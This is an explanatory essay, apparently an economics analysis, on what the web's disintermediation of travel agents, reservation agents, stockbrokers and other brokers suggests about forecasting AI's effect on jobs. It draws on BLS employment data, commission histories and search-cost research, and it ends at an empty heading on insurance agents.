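# What the web's effect on travel agents and brokers predicts about AI and jobs

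## What disintermediation means and how a job forecast can be checked

Disintermediation happens when buyers and sellers who once paid a go-between to bring them together start dealing with each other directly or through a website. From the mid-1990s, the web made this possible for air tickets, hotel rooms, shares, insurance and mortgages. Many people expected the travel agents, stockbrokers, insurance agents and estate agents who depended on those sales to all go out of business.

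Travel agents came closest, and they have been the standard example of a job killed off by the internet ever since. The Los Angeles Times, in *Are travel websites making travel agents obsolete?* (2013), reported that the job-search site CareerCast had listed them among "useless jobs", over the protests of their trade association. Fortune (2016) put their number at about half of what it had been in 2000. But the occupation still exists. *Travel Agents*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts and projects US employment by occupation, lists 61,500 travel agent jobs in 2025 and projects almost exactly as many in 2035. Most kinds of broker did not decline as travel agents did. In 2025 the BLS still counted more than a million real estate brokers and agents, and 618,000 insurance agents.

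People now cite travel agents when they argue about artificial intelligence and jobs. The example doesn't settle the argument, but the record of which intermediaries lost work in the web era makes it possible to check whether any forecasting method would have identified them beforehand. Forecasters apply several of the same methods to AI today.

### The terms, from one booking

In 1995, a couple in Chicago who wanted to fly to Rome in May and stay four nights would probably have called a travel agent. The agent is an intermediary, a person or firm that earns money by bringing buyers and sellers together. The agent's tasks include finding out what the couple want and can spend, looking up fares and schedules, adding up the cost, booking the flight and hotel, explaining the passport rules, and rebooking if the airline cancels. An occupation is a bundle of such tasks, a definition close to the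 one in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions*. Disintermediation happens when customers like this couple book on a website instead of through an agent.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. The figure depends on which list of tasks is used. The BLS profile of travel agents lists nine duties, and a booking site can clearly do three of them (find the fare, calculate the total and make the reservation), so exposure is a third. WageDex's *Travel Agents*, a page that republishes federal job data, lists eight leading tasks from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of job descriptions. The same site could do at least four of those (compute the cost, book, take payment and issue tickets), so exposure is at least half.

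Displacement means that a worker loses a job, or never gets one, because a technology or a customer now does the work. When customers stop calling, a travel agency may lay off an agent or leave a retiring agent's job unfilled. Both are displacement, although layoff figures include only the first.

Job losses can be smaller or larger than an occupation's exposure suggests. An agent who no longer has to search for fares by hand may serve more clients, in which case nobody loses a job. But a couple who book their own flight do not come back to buy passport advice separately, so the agency loses the whole booking, including the tasks that the website could not do.

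### Three things that "automation" can mean

In ordinary use "automation" covers at least three changes, and they leave the agent in quite different positions.

A machine can take over a task without replacing the agent who did it. Long before the web, travel agents used computer reservation systems such as Sabre, which searched fares for them. Customers would have noticed little change, but an agency could handle more bookings with the same staff, or the same number of bookings with fewer staff.

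The customer may instead do the task through a website. The couple spend an evening comparing forty flights on Expedia, and nobody pays them for the work. The human agent is gone, but an intermediary remains. Expedia is an online travel agency, a website that sells flights and hotels from many suppliers, and it stands between the couple and the airline much as the agent did. Fortune's *This startup is bringing travel agents back from the grave* (2016) pointed out that such sites leave inexperienced travellers with too much choice, which gives some of them a reason to go back to an adviser.

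The airline can also sell the seat itself, through its own website or by telephone. It can make an agent's position very difficult by ceasing to pay commission, which takes no new technology. By 2023, most people bought flights online, some from the airline's own site and others through Expedia and its rivals (Insider, *How the internet screwed up air travel*, 2023).

A forecasting method that rates what machines can do applies mainly to cases where a machine takes over the task. It doesn't measure whether customers will put up with doing the task themselves, which self-service also depends on, or who controls the product and who pays the intermediary, which direct selling depends on.

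### How the United States counts an occupation

Anyone who looks up the number of US travel agents in 2025 can find at least four answers.

| Count for 2025 | What it covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer survey (May) | Wage and salary jobs as a travel agent | 55,110 | WageDex, from BLS data |
| Projections matrix | Wage and salary jobs plus the self-employed | 61,500 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
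| Household survey | People who work as travel agents, self-employed included | 81,000 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Industry series | Everyone who works in a travel agency, whatever their job | 93,800 | FRED, from BLS data |

The employer survey is the most precise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 1.1 million establishments over three years on how many people they employ in each of some 830 occupations, according to its *Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics* overview. The bureau's *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* (2001) gave 124,030 travel agent jobs in 2000, with a relative standard error of only 2.5 per cent. But the survey leaves out the self-employed, and owners and partners in unincorporated firms, so when an agent leaves an agency to work alone, their move shows up as a lost job.

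The survey is also poorly suited to tracking a decline. Each estimate pools three years of answers, so a sudden drop shows up only gradually. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adopted a new system of occupation codes in 1999, later moved to the 2010 and 2018 revisions, and changed its estimation method in 2021. BLS does not encourage using the figures as a time series, but nearly everyone does because no other source offers the same detail.

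The household survey includes the self-employed because it asks people rather than firms. It samples about 60,000 households a month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics as quoted by the library news site infoDOCKET. That is a large sample for measuring national unemployment, but it probably includes only a few dozen travel agents in any month, because they were roughly one in every 2,000 employed Americans in 2025. The count may therefore jump from year to year even when the actual number of agents has not changed. *An improved estimate of self-employment hours* notes that data on the self-employed are difficult to work with because the group is small and people start and close businesses or work for themselves between salaried jobs. The 2025 figures are also flawed because they average eleven months instead of twelve, after a government shutdown prevented the October survey.

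The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its projections on a table called the National Employment Matrix. According to its *Employment Projections Data Overview*, the matrix combines the employer survey with a payroll survey and takes the self-employed from the household survey. The figures for travel agents roughly fit this description. The matrix counts 61,500 jobs, of which 12 per cent, or about 7,400, are held by the self-employed. That leaves about 54,100, close to the employer survey's 55,110.

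The household survey's figure of 81,000 is harder to reconcile with the other figures. It exceeds the matrix's figure by nearly 20,000, even though the matrix includes the self-employed. Sampling noise is one likely reason. Another is that official statistics count the owner of an incorporated one-person agency as its employee, but an employer survey may well miss that agency. Some people may also call themselves travel agents when their employer lists them under another title. It is unclear how much each factor contributes.

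FRED's *Employment for Administrative and Support and Waste Management and Remediation Services*, a series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes from BLS, counts jobs by industry, so it includes an agency's bookkeepers and managers and omits travel agents who work in other industries. Between 2000 and 2025 this count fell by 49 per cent, while the number of travel agents in the employer survey fell by 56 per cent.

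Differences of this size have led to disputes. When Business Insider repeated a claim by the consulting firm McKinsey that the US had less than half as many travel agents as 15 years earlier, the trade publication Travel Market Report responded with *Business Insider report slamming agents relies on faulty numbers*. The choice of starting year matters too. In a personal blog post, *What the Decline of Travel Agents Could Mean*, Eldred counted 111,130 agents at the start of the dot-com bubble and 68,680 in 2016, a fall of 38 per cent. Starting from the 2000 figure would have made the fall 45 per cent.

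Unofficial counts can be even less accurate. The Hustle's *Travel agents are back in business* cites a finding that the number of travel agents on LinkedIn rose 63 per cent between 2024 and 2025. FRED shows employment in travel agencies falling by about 4 per cent over the same year. The LinkedIn count may include people who sell only a couple of cruises a year to friends.

### Four tests of a forecast

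A back-test checks a forecasting method against outcomes that are already known. A method can be right in one respect and wrong in another, so a back-test should separately judge its forecasts of direction (whether jobs rose or fell), ranking (whether the occupations it marked as worse off did worse than the others), size, and timing.

Some forecasts can be put to more of these tests than others. In 2016 Fortune quoted a Labor Department forecast that employment of travel agents would drop 12 per cent by 2024. That forecast gives a direction, a size and a date, so anyone can compare it with what happened. CareerCast's "useless" gives neither a size nor a date, so its defenders can always say that the end is still coming. An exposure score falls between the two. It can rank occupations, but it gives no date or number of jobs, and it gives no direction without a further assumption. The Bureau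 of Labor Statistics makes the most checkable forecasts, but it warns that its projections for single occupations are open to error because many unknown factors may affect the economy in the meantime.

Timing deserves more weight than it usually gets. A forecast that an occupation will shrink is little help to a twenty-year-old choosing a career if the decline comes thirty years later, and the forecast can do harm if it comes out after the jobs have gone.

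A score must also predate an event to count as a forecast of it. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published their estimates of each occupation's chance of full computerisation in 2013, when most of the fall in travel agents was already over. Eldred compared the fall with their score, which is worth doing, but the comparison tests whether the score describes the past. A good match is weak evidence that the score can predict, because its builders could see what had already happened. A poor match is more informative, although the agents who remained by 2013 may have been doing different work from those who left. If researchers build an index today from job descriptions that predate the web, the descriptions are free of hindsight, but hindsight may still influence the choice of what to measure.

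A fair back-test must also take its starting and ending figures from the same source and fix its set of occupations in advance, so that nobody can drop the ones that score badly. The test occupations are travel agents, reservation and ticket agents, real estate agents and brokers, securities sales agents, insurance sales agents, and loan officers. All six dealt with customers in markets where the web offered another way to buy.

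These occupations differ in ways that affect the tests. Reservation and ticket agents take bookings and sell tickets, typically for the airline or hotel chain itself, so they are not really intermediaries. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* defines them separately from travel agents. They are a helpful comparison because the web could take over their tasks, but there was no go-between to cut out. Loan officers are hard to measure because the bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* merges them with credit counsellors. The employer survey is the weaker source for real estate, where many agents work for themselves.

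A method that picked its biggest loser at random from the six would choose travel agents one time in six, so a single correct call proves very little.

### Three lessons people draw from the case

Martin Alderson warns software developers that travel agents had ten years to adapt and mostly did not, and that developers will have less time because AI is spreading faster than online booking did. On this view, a developer who only turns requirements into code is in the same position as the generalist agent who typed customers' requests into Sabre.

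The travel trade's usual, reassuring account of the internet comes from the agents who stayed in the profession. They heard for decades that the internet would put them out of business, learned to use it, and expect to do the same with AI because clients value an adviser who knows them. A 2025 Travel Weekly Asia column, *Déjà vu or disruption*, reports this as the view of the vast majority, and Karryon's *AI is booking travel* likewise stresses that agents have survived every prediction of their extinction. This account leaves out the agents who left the profession, whom Alderson puts at around 60,000 between 2000 and 2020.

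The columnist in Travel Weekly Asia reports the reassurance but rejects it, arguing that AI differs in kind from the web. The web gave clients prices and information but still left room for experts to interpret them, whereas AI might give clients knowledgeable advice at home at any hour. This is a conjecture, and the columnist offers no employment data to support it. If it is correct, it weakens both Alderson's warning and the trade's optimism, since both assume that the web's effects are a guide to AI's.

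## What happened to travel agents, and how much of it the web caused

Travel agents' payroll jobs fell by 56 per cent between 2000 and 2025, an average of 3.2 per cent a year, but nearly all the losses came in three bursts with long flat stretches in between. Some of the jobs went because customers switched to Expedia and stopped calling agents. But the airlines, whose tickets made up more than half of agencies' sales, also stopped paying agents commission, and the attacks of September 2001, two recessions and a pandemic each reduced travel.

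### The number of agents since 2000

The table uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' employer survey. The figures for 2004 to 2011 come from *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2004*, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*. The 2025 figure comes from WageDex, which republishes it.

| Survey date | Travel agent jobs | Change since the row above | Per cent |
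|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 124,030 | | |
| November 2004 | 88,480 | −35,550 | −29 |
| May 2008 | 86,420 | −2,060 | −2 |
| May 2011 | 67,490 | −18,930 | −22 |
| May 2016 | 68,680 | +1,190 | +2 |
| May 2020 | 55,180 | −13,500 | −20 |
| May 2025 | 55,110 | −70 | 0 |

The three large falls account for all but about 900 of the 68,920 jobs lost, and the first accounts for just over half. The average rate of decline therefore depends heavily on the years chosen. It was 5.4 per cent a year from 2000 to 2011 and 1.4 per cent a year from 2011 to 2025. Anyone who extended the earlier trend in 2011 would have expected about 31,000 agents in 2025.

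The survey pools three years of answers, so most of those behind the May 2020 figure predate the pandemic. That figure is therefore probably not the pandemic low, which may have come in 2021 or 2022. The count had risen to 58,250 by May 2023, but that gain was gone by May 2025. It is unclear how much of the fall between 2016 and 2020 came before the pandemic.

The number of travel agents probably stayed close to flat in the late 1990s. Eldred's figure for the start of the dot-com bubble, 111,130, implies growth of about 12 per cent by 2000. But according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity growth in travel agencies* (2004), total hours worked in the industry rose by only 0.1 per cent a year between 1995 and 2000. Agencies could hardly have added that many agents with total hours almost unchanged unless they cut many other staff. Some of the apparent growth may come from the 1999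 change in occupation codes.

### Agencies, offices and people who work for themselves

Official sources also disagree about how many travel agencies there were, and about when the number peaked. They are mostly counting different things.

The main sources count travel agencies in different ways. Congress set up the National Commission to Ensure Consumer Information and Choice in the Airline Industry to study the trade. Its final report, *Upheaval in travel distribution* (2002), counts firms accredited to sell airline tickets in the chapter *The Travel Agency System Today*. *Domestic Aviation* (1999), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives a much higher number of "agencies", apparently because it counts every accredited office. *E-Commerce's Impact on the Travel Agency Industry* (2001), which Heartland Information Research wrote for the Small Business Administration, gives a later figure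 for those offices. *E-commerce and the Market Structure of Retail Industries* (2008), by the economists Goldmanis, Hortacsu and colleagues, uses Census Bureau data on offices with paid staff.

| What the source counts | Peak | Later figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited firms | 23,937 (1994) | 16,470 (June 2002) | National Commission |
| Accredited offices | 33,715 (1996) | 29,018 (August 2001) | GAO; Heartland Information Research |
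| Offices with paid staff | 29,452 (1997) | 18,860 (2003) | Goldmanis and colleagues |

The peaks differ partly because agencies were merging. When a firm bought a rival and kept both offices open, the number of firms fell but the number of offices did not. This difference affects the argument about causes, because the airlines first cut commissions in 1995. The count of firms suggests that the trade began to shrink immediately, but the Census count shows that it kept adding offices for two more years.

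An agency that sells only cruises and package tours doesn't need accreditation, and the American Society of Travel Agents, the trade association, said in 1999 that there might be as many as 10,000 such agencies. Some of the closures in the accredited counts are therefore agencies that stopped selling airline tickets but stayed in business. But the Census count, which doesn't depend on accreditation, fell by 36 per cent between 1997 and 2003, so most of the closures must have been real.

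The employer survey also misses self-employed agents. Many are independent contractors who sell from home under a larger agency's name and share its commission. As early as 2001, Heartland Information Research described small agencies closing their shopfronts and moving into home offices. If thousands of agents made this move, the survey overstates the decline.

The exaggeration cannot be large, though. Even if no agents were self-employed in 2000, which is implausible, adding the roughly 7,400 self-employed agents in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for 2025 to that year's payroll count would leave a fall of about 50 per cent. The household survey's much higher figure of 81,000 agents in 2025 is still 35 per cent below the 2000 payroll count.

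The rise in travel agents on LinkedIn since 2024 has no counterpart in the payroll count, which fell by 5 per cent between 2023 and 2025. Data USA, a statistics site, counts 58,259 agents in 2024 and 62,956 in 2014. (It describes the difference, 7.46 per cent, as an annual average, but it is the total for the decade.)

### How agents earned their money

Before the web, airlines had no cheap way to reach millions of scattered customers, so they sold tickets through agents. Airlines also built the agents' main tool, the computer reservation system. Systems such as Sabre began as airlines' own records of unsold seats, and the airlines then put terminals in agencies so that agents could search and book directly.

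Travel agents did not charge customers for their help. They kept a commission on each ticket they sold and passed the rest of the fare to the airline through a central clearing house. When the government deregulated air fares in 1978, commissions averaged about 8 per cent and agents sold roughly half of all tickets, according to GAO. Fares then became so complicated that travellers needed help to understand them. Airlines raised commissions to compete for agents' business, and paid bonuses, known as overrides, to agencies that met sales targets. By 1993 agents were selling 85 per cent of tickets, usually for 10 per cent of the fare.

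The airlines took this income away in stages. The dates below come from the National Commission, and the dollar amounts show what an agent would have earned on two domestic round trips.

| Date | Change to domestic commission | On a $300 ticket | On an $800 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 10 per cent, no limit | $30 | $80 |
| February 1995 | Limit of $50 | $30 | $50 |
| September 1997 | Rate cut to 8 per cent | $24 | $50 |
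| October 1999 | Rate cut to 5 per cent | $15 | $40 |
| August 2001 | Limit cut to $20 | $15 | $20 |
| March 2002 | Commission abolished | $0 | $0 |

In November 1998 the airlines also limited commission on international tickets to $100. They kept paying bonuses, called overrides, to agencies that sold in volume, and the National Commission understood that these bonuses rose after March 2002. Small agencies rarely qualified for them.

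At first, rising sales made up for the lower commission rates. Agents' total commission income peaked at $6.64 billion in 1997, two years after the first cut. Their air sales kept growing until 2000, when they reached $83.5 billion, but the airlines paid only $4.8 billion in commission on those sales. GAO calculated that agents would have earned up to $4.3 billion more between 1995 and 1998 if rates had stayed at their peak. That is an upper limit because it assumes the airlines passed on none of their savings as lower fares, which would have sold more tickets and so earned agents more commission.

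Agents responded by charging customers fees. Fewer than 3 per cent of the trade association's members charged a service fee before 1995, and 88 per cent did in 2000. The average fee for issuing an air ticket was $13, less than half the $30 an agent had once earned on a $300 fare. A consultant to the National Commission thought that agents could charge up to $25 without losing many customers, but that holidaymakers would resist $40. Airlines added no such fee when they sold seats themselves, so a customer could now pay less for the same seat by booking directly.

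### Online sales, the 2001 attacks and the recessions

Almost nobody was buying air tickets on the web when the cuts began. Airlines put information on their websites in 1995 and started taking bookings there a year later. According to Heartland Information Research, online sales of all kinds of travel came to about $400 million in 1997 and $15.4 billion in 2000. The 2000 figure was still only 7 per cent of the total.

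Travel agents' share of ticket sales had already fallen from 85 per cent in 1993 to 75 per cent in 1996, on the airline trade association's estimates. The airlines must have gained most of that ten-point shift by selling tickets over the telephone and at their own counters. Frequent-flyer schemes, which American Airlines had started in the early 1980s, let airlines deal directly with their best customers long before they had websites.

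Online sales gained quickly on travel agents' sales after 2000, at least among holidaymakers and business travellers whose employers did not manage their trips. In 2001 traditional agents made 49.6 per cent of air sales to these customers, airline websites 18.0 per cent and online travel agencies 12.8 per cent; airline call centres made the rest. The web's share was about 31 per cent, and the research firm PhoCusWright expected it to exceed half by 2004.

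The Bureau of Labor Statistics' output and hours figures show how this affected work inside agencies. The figures cover the whole industry, including online travel agencies.

| Period | Output, per cent a year | Hours worked | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1995 | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| 1995–2000 | +3.0 | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| 2001 | −13.1 | −7.0 | about −7 |
| 2002 | −0.4 | −13.2 | +14.7 |

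In the early 1990s, travel agencies hired more people as they sold more travel. In the late 1990s, their sales kept growing, but the hours their staff worked barely rose. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier rate, the industry would have needed about 14 per cent more hours by 2000. The bureau points to the shrinking share of very small offices and the growth of internet-only firms, which need no local staff. So the first effect on employment was probably that agencies didn't hire people they otherwise would have.

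Then the attacks of September 2001 hit an industry already in recession. Output fell by 13 per cent that year. Agencies kept many of their staff at first, then let them go in 2002. Over the two years, output fell by 13 per cent and hours by 19 per cent. Roughly two-thirds of the lost hours match lost business, and the remaining third came from doing the same business with fewer people.

That division probably understates the web's part. The industry's output still included sales that moved from high-street agencies to Expedia, but not sales that moved to airlines' own websites, so some of the apparent travel slump was customers booking directly with airlines. The airlines also stopped paying commission on domestic tickets in March 2002, in the middle of the slump, and agencies closed 1,988 offices in the first eight months of that year, 32 per cent more than in the same months of 2001.

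Agencies didn't rehire once the economy recovered, as they should have if the attacks and the recession had been the whole cause. The payroll count fell from 88,480 in late 2004 to 86,420 in 2008, through years of economic growth. Agencies didn't rehire after the next recession either. The count fell by 22 per cent in three years and then stayed level until 2016. The commission cuts can't be the immediate cause of this second fall, because by then the airlines had no standard domestic commission left to abolish. Most likely, the recession gave agencies a reason to let people go, and when customers started travelling again they had another way to book.

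### A comparison with bookshops and car dealers

Goldmanis and colleagues made the most careful attempt to separate these causes. They modelled how an industry changes when customers can search more easily, then tested the model on travel agencies, bookshops and new-car dealers.

In the model, many firms sell the same product at different prices, and customers must visit a firm to learn its price. Each visit takes time and trouble, a search cost that varies from person to person. Suppose half of all agencies charge $300 for a trip and half charge $340. For a customer who has a quote of $340, one more visit has an even chance of saving $40, so it saves her $20 on average. If avoiding the trouble of that visit is worth more than $20 to her, she stops looking and pays $340.

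Customers like her keep the expensive agencies in business. If the web cuts the trouble of getting another quote to a dollar or two, she keeps looking until she finds $300. The expensive agencies must then lower their prices, and the ones with the highest costs can no longer cover their rent. They close. Cheaper firms take over their customers and make more profit than before. In general terms, a customer with search cost *s* accepts any price up to a limit *r*, at which the expected saving from one more visit just equals *s*:

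*s* = ∫₀^*r* (*r* − *p*) *f*(*p*) d*p*

Here *f*(*p*) describes how common each price *p* is. When *s* falls, *r* falls with it, and customers become harder to please.

Lower search costs do not always reduce the number of firms. In an earlier version of the paper, under the same title, Emre, Hortacsu and Syverson (2005) showed that the number is certain to fall if searching gets easier for the people who find it hardest, who would otherwise accept the highest price on the market. If the web helps only keen bargain-hunters, who were avoiding the expensive agencies anyway, those agencies lose nothing. In the 2008 version, the economists allowed more fully for firms entering and leaving. They could no longer prove whether the number of firms would rise or fall, so they relied on simulations, in which it fell. They proved the shift from high-cost to low-cost firms only for the case where search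 costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum.

To test this, they used Census counts of offices from 1994 to 2003 and grouped US counties into 345 local markets. A survey of about 55,000 people recorded when each first bought anything online. The economists had no data on firms' costs, so they treated small offices as high-cost, which is reasonable on average but will be wrong for some.

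The national totals fit the model. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of travel agency offices with one to four staff fell by a third, and the number with five to nine almost halved. The number with 100 or more rose from 139 to 174. Within local markets, a rise of 15 percentage points in the share of people buying online was associated with a 13 per cent drop in the number of the smallest offices and a 21 per cent drop in the number with five to nine staff.

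But online buying rose and small agencies closed everywhere during these years, so the two would move together even if neither caused the other. The economists therefore removed whatever was common to all markets in a given year and tested whether more offices closed where online buying grew unusually fast.

Markets where online buying grew faster lost more bookshops, and the losses were among shops with fewer than 20 staff. The number of car dealers with 20 to 49 staff fell where online buying grew fastest, by about 3.5 per cent for the same 15-point rise, but the number of larger dealers grew, and so did the total. Franchise laws stopped manufacturers from selling cars directly, so customers could use the web to choose between dealers but not to avoid them.

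Towns where online buying grew quickly lost no more travel agencies than towns where it grew slowly. The estimate for all travel agencies is precise enough to rule out a local effect as large as the one for bookshops.

Goldmanis and colleagues attribute the difference to the commission cuts. Airlines set commissions nationally, and the economists knew of no airline that had cut them more in places where online sales were growing faster. An agent in a town with hardly any internet users lost the same $15 or $30 a ticket as an agent in San Francisco.

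This explanation fits the dates, but the statistics do not prove it. The comparison removes everything that affected all areas in a given year, which includes the recession and the attacks as well as the commission cuts, so any nationwide shock would produce the same null result. The comparison does count against the simplest explanation, that agencies closed because people nearby started booking online.

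### Why the web was still a cause

The web cannot have prompted the first commission cut by taking sales away, because airlines were not yet selling tickets there. US airlines had other reasons to cut commission, since they had made an operating loss of nearly $2.5 billion in 1992 and it was their fourth-largest expense after labour, fuel and aircraft. Agents also turned out to have little power to retaliate. Delta announced the $50 limit first and lost no business from agents. TWA went back to paying full commission for several months, but gained no sales and restored the limit.

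Abolishing commission was riskier for the airlines than trimming it. Agents who earn nothing from an airline have a reason to steer customers to a rival, but that threat is weaker if customers can easily book for themselves. The web also made direct selling cheaper. GAO cites a 1999 estimate that America West spent $23 to sell a ticket through a traditional agent, $13 through its own telephone staff and $6 through its website. Without the web, the airlines would probably have trimmed commission but not abolished it while most of their customers still depended on agents.

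Cost was only part of the airlines' motive. Alamdari (2002) lists both cutting costs and gaining direct contact with clients, and the National Commission thought control over passengers was at least as important as cost. An agent who compares airlines makes it harder for any one of them to keep a customer. Airlines sometimes offered fares on their own websites that were hundreds of dollars below what agents could find. Saving on fees could not explain discounts that large, because a booking through an agent's reservation system cost the airline only about $11 in fees.

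The web and the commission cuts also each made the other more damaging to agents. The cuts forced agents to charge fees, which made booking direct cheaper than using an agent, and the web made booking direct easy. It therefore makes little sense to assign the web a percentage of the lost jobs. The evidence is consistent with the web having made the losses permanent, the airlines' decisions having spread them across the country, and the recessions and the attacks having largely determined when they came.

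The National Commission blamed much the same mix of causes. According to TravelMole's *Report rules out help for US agents* (2002), it told Congress that agents' problems came from economic forces that regulation could not address, and it recommended no rescue.

### Which agencies shrank and which grew

Agents who sold simple air tickets from a small local office were in the most trouble. GAO cites a trade survey in which 62 per cent of agencies with sales under $1 million made a profit in 1997, compared with 92 per cent of those with sales above $5 million. Small agencies had high fixed costs for the number of tickets they sold, and they were the least likely to receive overrides.

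How far customers still relied on agents varied widely from one product to another. Heartland Information Research reported these shares from around 2000:

| Product | Share that travel agents booked (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Cruises | 95 |
| Package tours | 90 |
| Domestic air tickets | 52 |
| Car hire | 50 |
| Domestic hotel rooms | 25 |

Cruise lines also paid agents far more than airlines did. Their commissions ran from 15 to 18 per cent, so an agent earned at least $300 on a $2,000 cruise, as much as on 20 air tickets at $300 each in late 1999. Many agencies shifted towards cruises. Air tickets fell from 61 per cent of agency sales in 1995 to 54 per cent by the end of the decade, and cruises reached 19 per cent.

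The commission cuts also hit online travel agencies. Airlines paid them less than they paid human agents, typically no more than $10 a ticket, and by 2001 some airlines paid them nothing. PCTravel, which Heartland describes as the country's first online travel agency, closed in 1997 because customers looked up flights on its site and then booked with the airline. Expedia survived partly by doing what the human agents did. In early 2001 it made less than a quarter of its revenue from air tickets, and it was buying hotel rooms and other travel in bulk to resell at a profit.

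Corporate travel went to the larger agencies. Agencies had once won company accounts by handing back part of their airline commission. When there was little commission left to share, they charged companies a management fee or a fee per transaction, which suited agencies that could handle thousands of trips. By 1999 the 50 largest agencies made 38 per cent of all agency sales. But by 2001 online booking systems that let companies book for themselves were already taking over some of this work.

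The evidence on luxury and specialist travel is weaker, because the BLS counts all travel agents together. Phocuswright's *The Once and Future Agent*, which covers 2009 to 2013, reports that the number of leisure agents fell steeply and that those who remained changed their focus. TravelPulse's *Twenty Years After the Commission Caps* argues that the survivors came to specialise in particular kinds of travel, and that losing commission helped them by forcing the change. Like the trade's other reassurances, this argument leaves out the agents who left. The column also reports that Delta, the first airline to limit commission in 1995, is again paying it to some agents, though no longer at a standard 10 per cent.

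## What happened to estate agents, stockbrokers, insurance agents and loan officers

Since around 2000, payroll jobs in four of the six test occupations have grown faster than US payroll employment as a whole, which rose by about a fifth. Only travel agents and the reservation and ticket agents who mostly work for airlines have shrunk.

The 2025 counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), and most of the earlier ones come from older rounds of the same employer survey. The starting figures for insurance and real estate are a year later than the others and come from the Bureau's *2001 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates*. Two rows use household data. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) has the longest series for reservation agents but covers only full-time employees. Data USA's *Real estate brokers & sales agents* includes the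 self-employed but starts in 2014.

| Occupation | Around 2000 | 2019 | Latest | Change to 2019 | Change to latest | Change in definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agents | 124,030 | 66,670 | 55,110 | −46% | −56% | |
| Reservation and ticket agents (full-time, household survey) | 174,000 | 103,000 | 120,000 | −41% | −31% | Now covers all lodging, where it once named only large hotel chains |
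| Real estate agents and brokers (employees) | 157,310 (2001) | 205,060 | 239,470 | +30% | +52% | |
| Real estate agents and brokers (self-employed included) | 517,536 (2014) | | 679,822 (2024) | | +31% | |
| Securities sales agents | 269,310 | 437,880 | 489,570 | +63% | +82% | From "selling" financial services to "providing" them |
| Insurance sales agents | 269,000 (2001) | 410,050 | 479,100 | +52% | +78% | |
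| Loan officers | 203,530 | 308,700 (2020) | 274,330 | +52% | +35% | Now names payday loan officers |

The data show clearly which occupations lost jobs, but less clearly how many jobs the others gained. The employer survey shows only about a third as many estate agents as the count that includes the self-employed, and household data contradict its figures for securities agents.

### Reservation and ticket agents

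Reservation and ticket agents did the work most like a travel agent's. They took bookings by telephone and sold tickets, and passengers can now book and buy tickets themselves on an airline's website. But the airline paid these agents a wage, so they had no commission to lose. In 2008 airlines employed 104,270 of them and travel arrangement firms employed 22,880, according to *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2008*.

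They lost work at least as fast as travel agents did. Their number in the FRED series fell from 174,000 in 2000 to 80,000 in 2011, a drop of 54 per cent, while travel agents' payroll jobs fell by 46 per cent. This suggests that online booking could remove much of the work even without commission cuts. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks of 2001 hurt both occupations. During the 2000s, United, Delta and other large airlines also cut staff in bankruptcy, and check-in kiosks spread through airports.

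After 2011 the number of travel agents fell further, but the number of reservation agents did not. The household series is too noisy to show how far reservation agents recovered. It jumps from 89,000 in 2024 to 120,000 in 2025, which is hard to believe for an established occupation. The average for the last three years is 107,000, 31 per cent below the average for 2000 to 2002. Data USA's *Reservation & transportation ticket agents & travel clerks* shows almost no change between 2014 and 2024, and the employer survey shows a fall of 4 per cent between 2019 and 2025.

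Websites could not do all of these agents' work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says their tasks include checking baggage and directing passengers to the right concourse or platform, and an airline needs someone at the airport to do this however the passenger bought the ticket.

### Stockbrokers

In 1990 a full-service stockbroker quoted prices over the telephone, suggested shares to buy, placed the order and took a commission. But brokerage had begun to split into full-service and discount firms long before the web. In May 1975 US regulators ended fixed commissions, and discount firms such as Charles Schwab began charging less to take orders from customers who wanted no advice.

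The web took over order-taking from stockbrokers. By 1998 Schwab was charging $29.95 for an online trade. Merrill Lynch, the largest full-service broker, resisted, and the head of its brokerage business called internet trading a serious threat to Americans' financial lives. But in 1999 Merrill began offering online trades at Schwab's price. Competition kept pushing prices down until October 2019, when Schwab cut its online commission on US shares from $4.95 to zero. Its main rivals followed within days.

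By then firms had other ways to earn money. Online brokers collect interest on the cash that customers leave in their accounts, and many take payments from trading firms for sending them orders. Human brokers increasingly charged a yearly fee for advice and management, often about 1 per cent of the customer's investments. Merrill had introduced such accounts in 1999 alongside its online service. At 1 per cent, a customer with $200,000 pays $2,000 a year even if she never trades, which is about what a firm would collect from 67 trades at $29.95 each.

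Clients pay a stockbroker's fee themselves, so the companies whose shares he buys for them have no say in it. Airlines could abolish travel agents' commission because the airlines paid it.

A stockbroker must pass an examination and register before dealing with the public. But an online firm could register too and then let customers place their own orders, so the requirement did not prevent order-taking from being automated.

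Payroll jobs dipped after share prices crashed from 2000 to 2002, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 245,280 securities sales agents in May 2003. The count was 437,880 by May 2019, a few months before Schwab abolished its commission, and has since risen another 12 per cent.

Household data show a decline instead. Data USA's *Securities, commodities, & financial services sales agents* gives 252,429 people in 2014 and 209,310 in 2024, a fall of 17 per cent. The employer survey's latest count is more than twice as high, even though it leaves out the self-employed.

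The definition probably explains much of the gap. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2021*, it includes people who "provide financial services to businesses and individuals". A bank could reasonably put its branch sales staff in that category, while the same people, asked at home what they do, might call themselves bankers. Brokers who moved from taking orders to giving advice may also have left the category, because the bureau counts personal financial advisers separately. There were 266,800 of these advisers on payrolls in 2025.

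More people therefore probably earn a living from selling investments and investment advice now than in 2000. It is much more doubtful whether the number of stockbrokers, as a customer in 1990 would have understood the term, has also grown.

### Insurance agents

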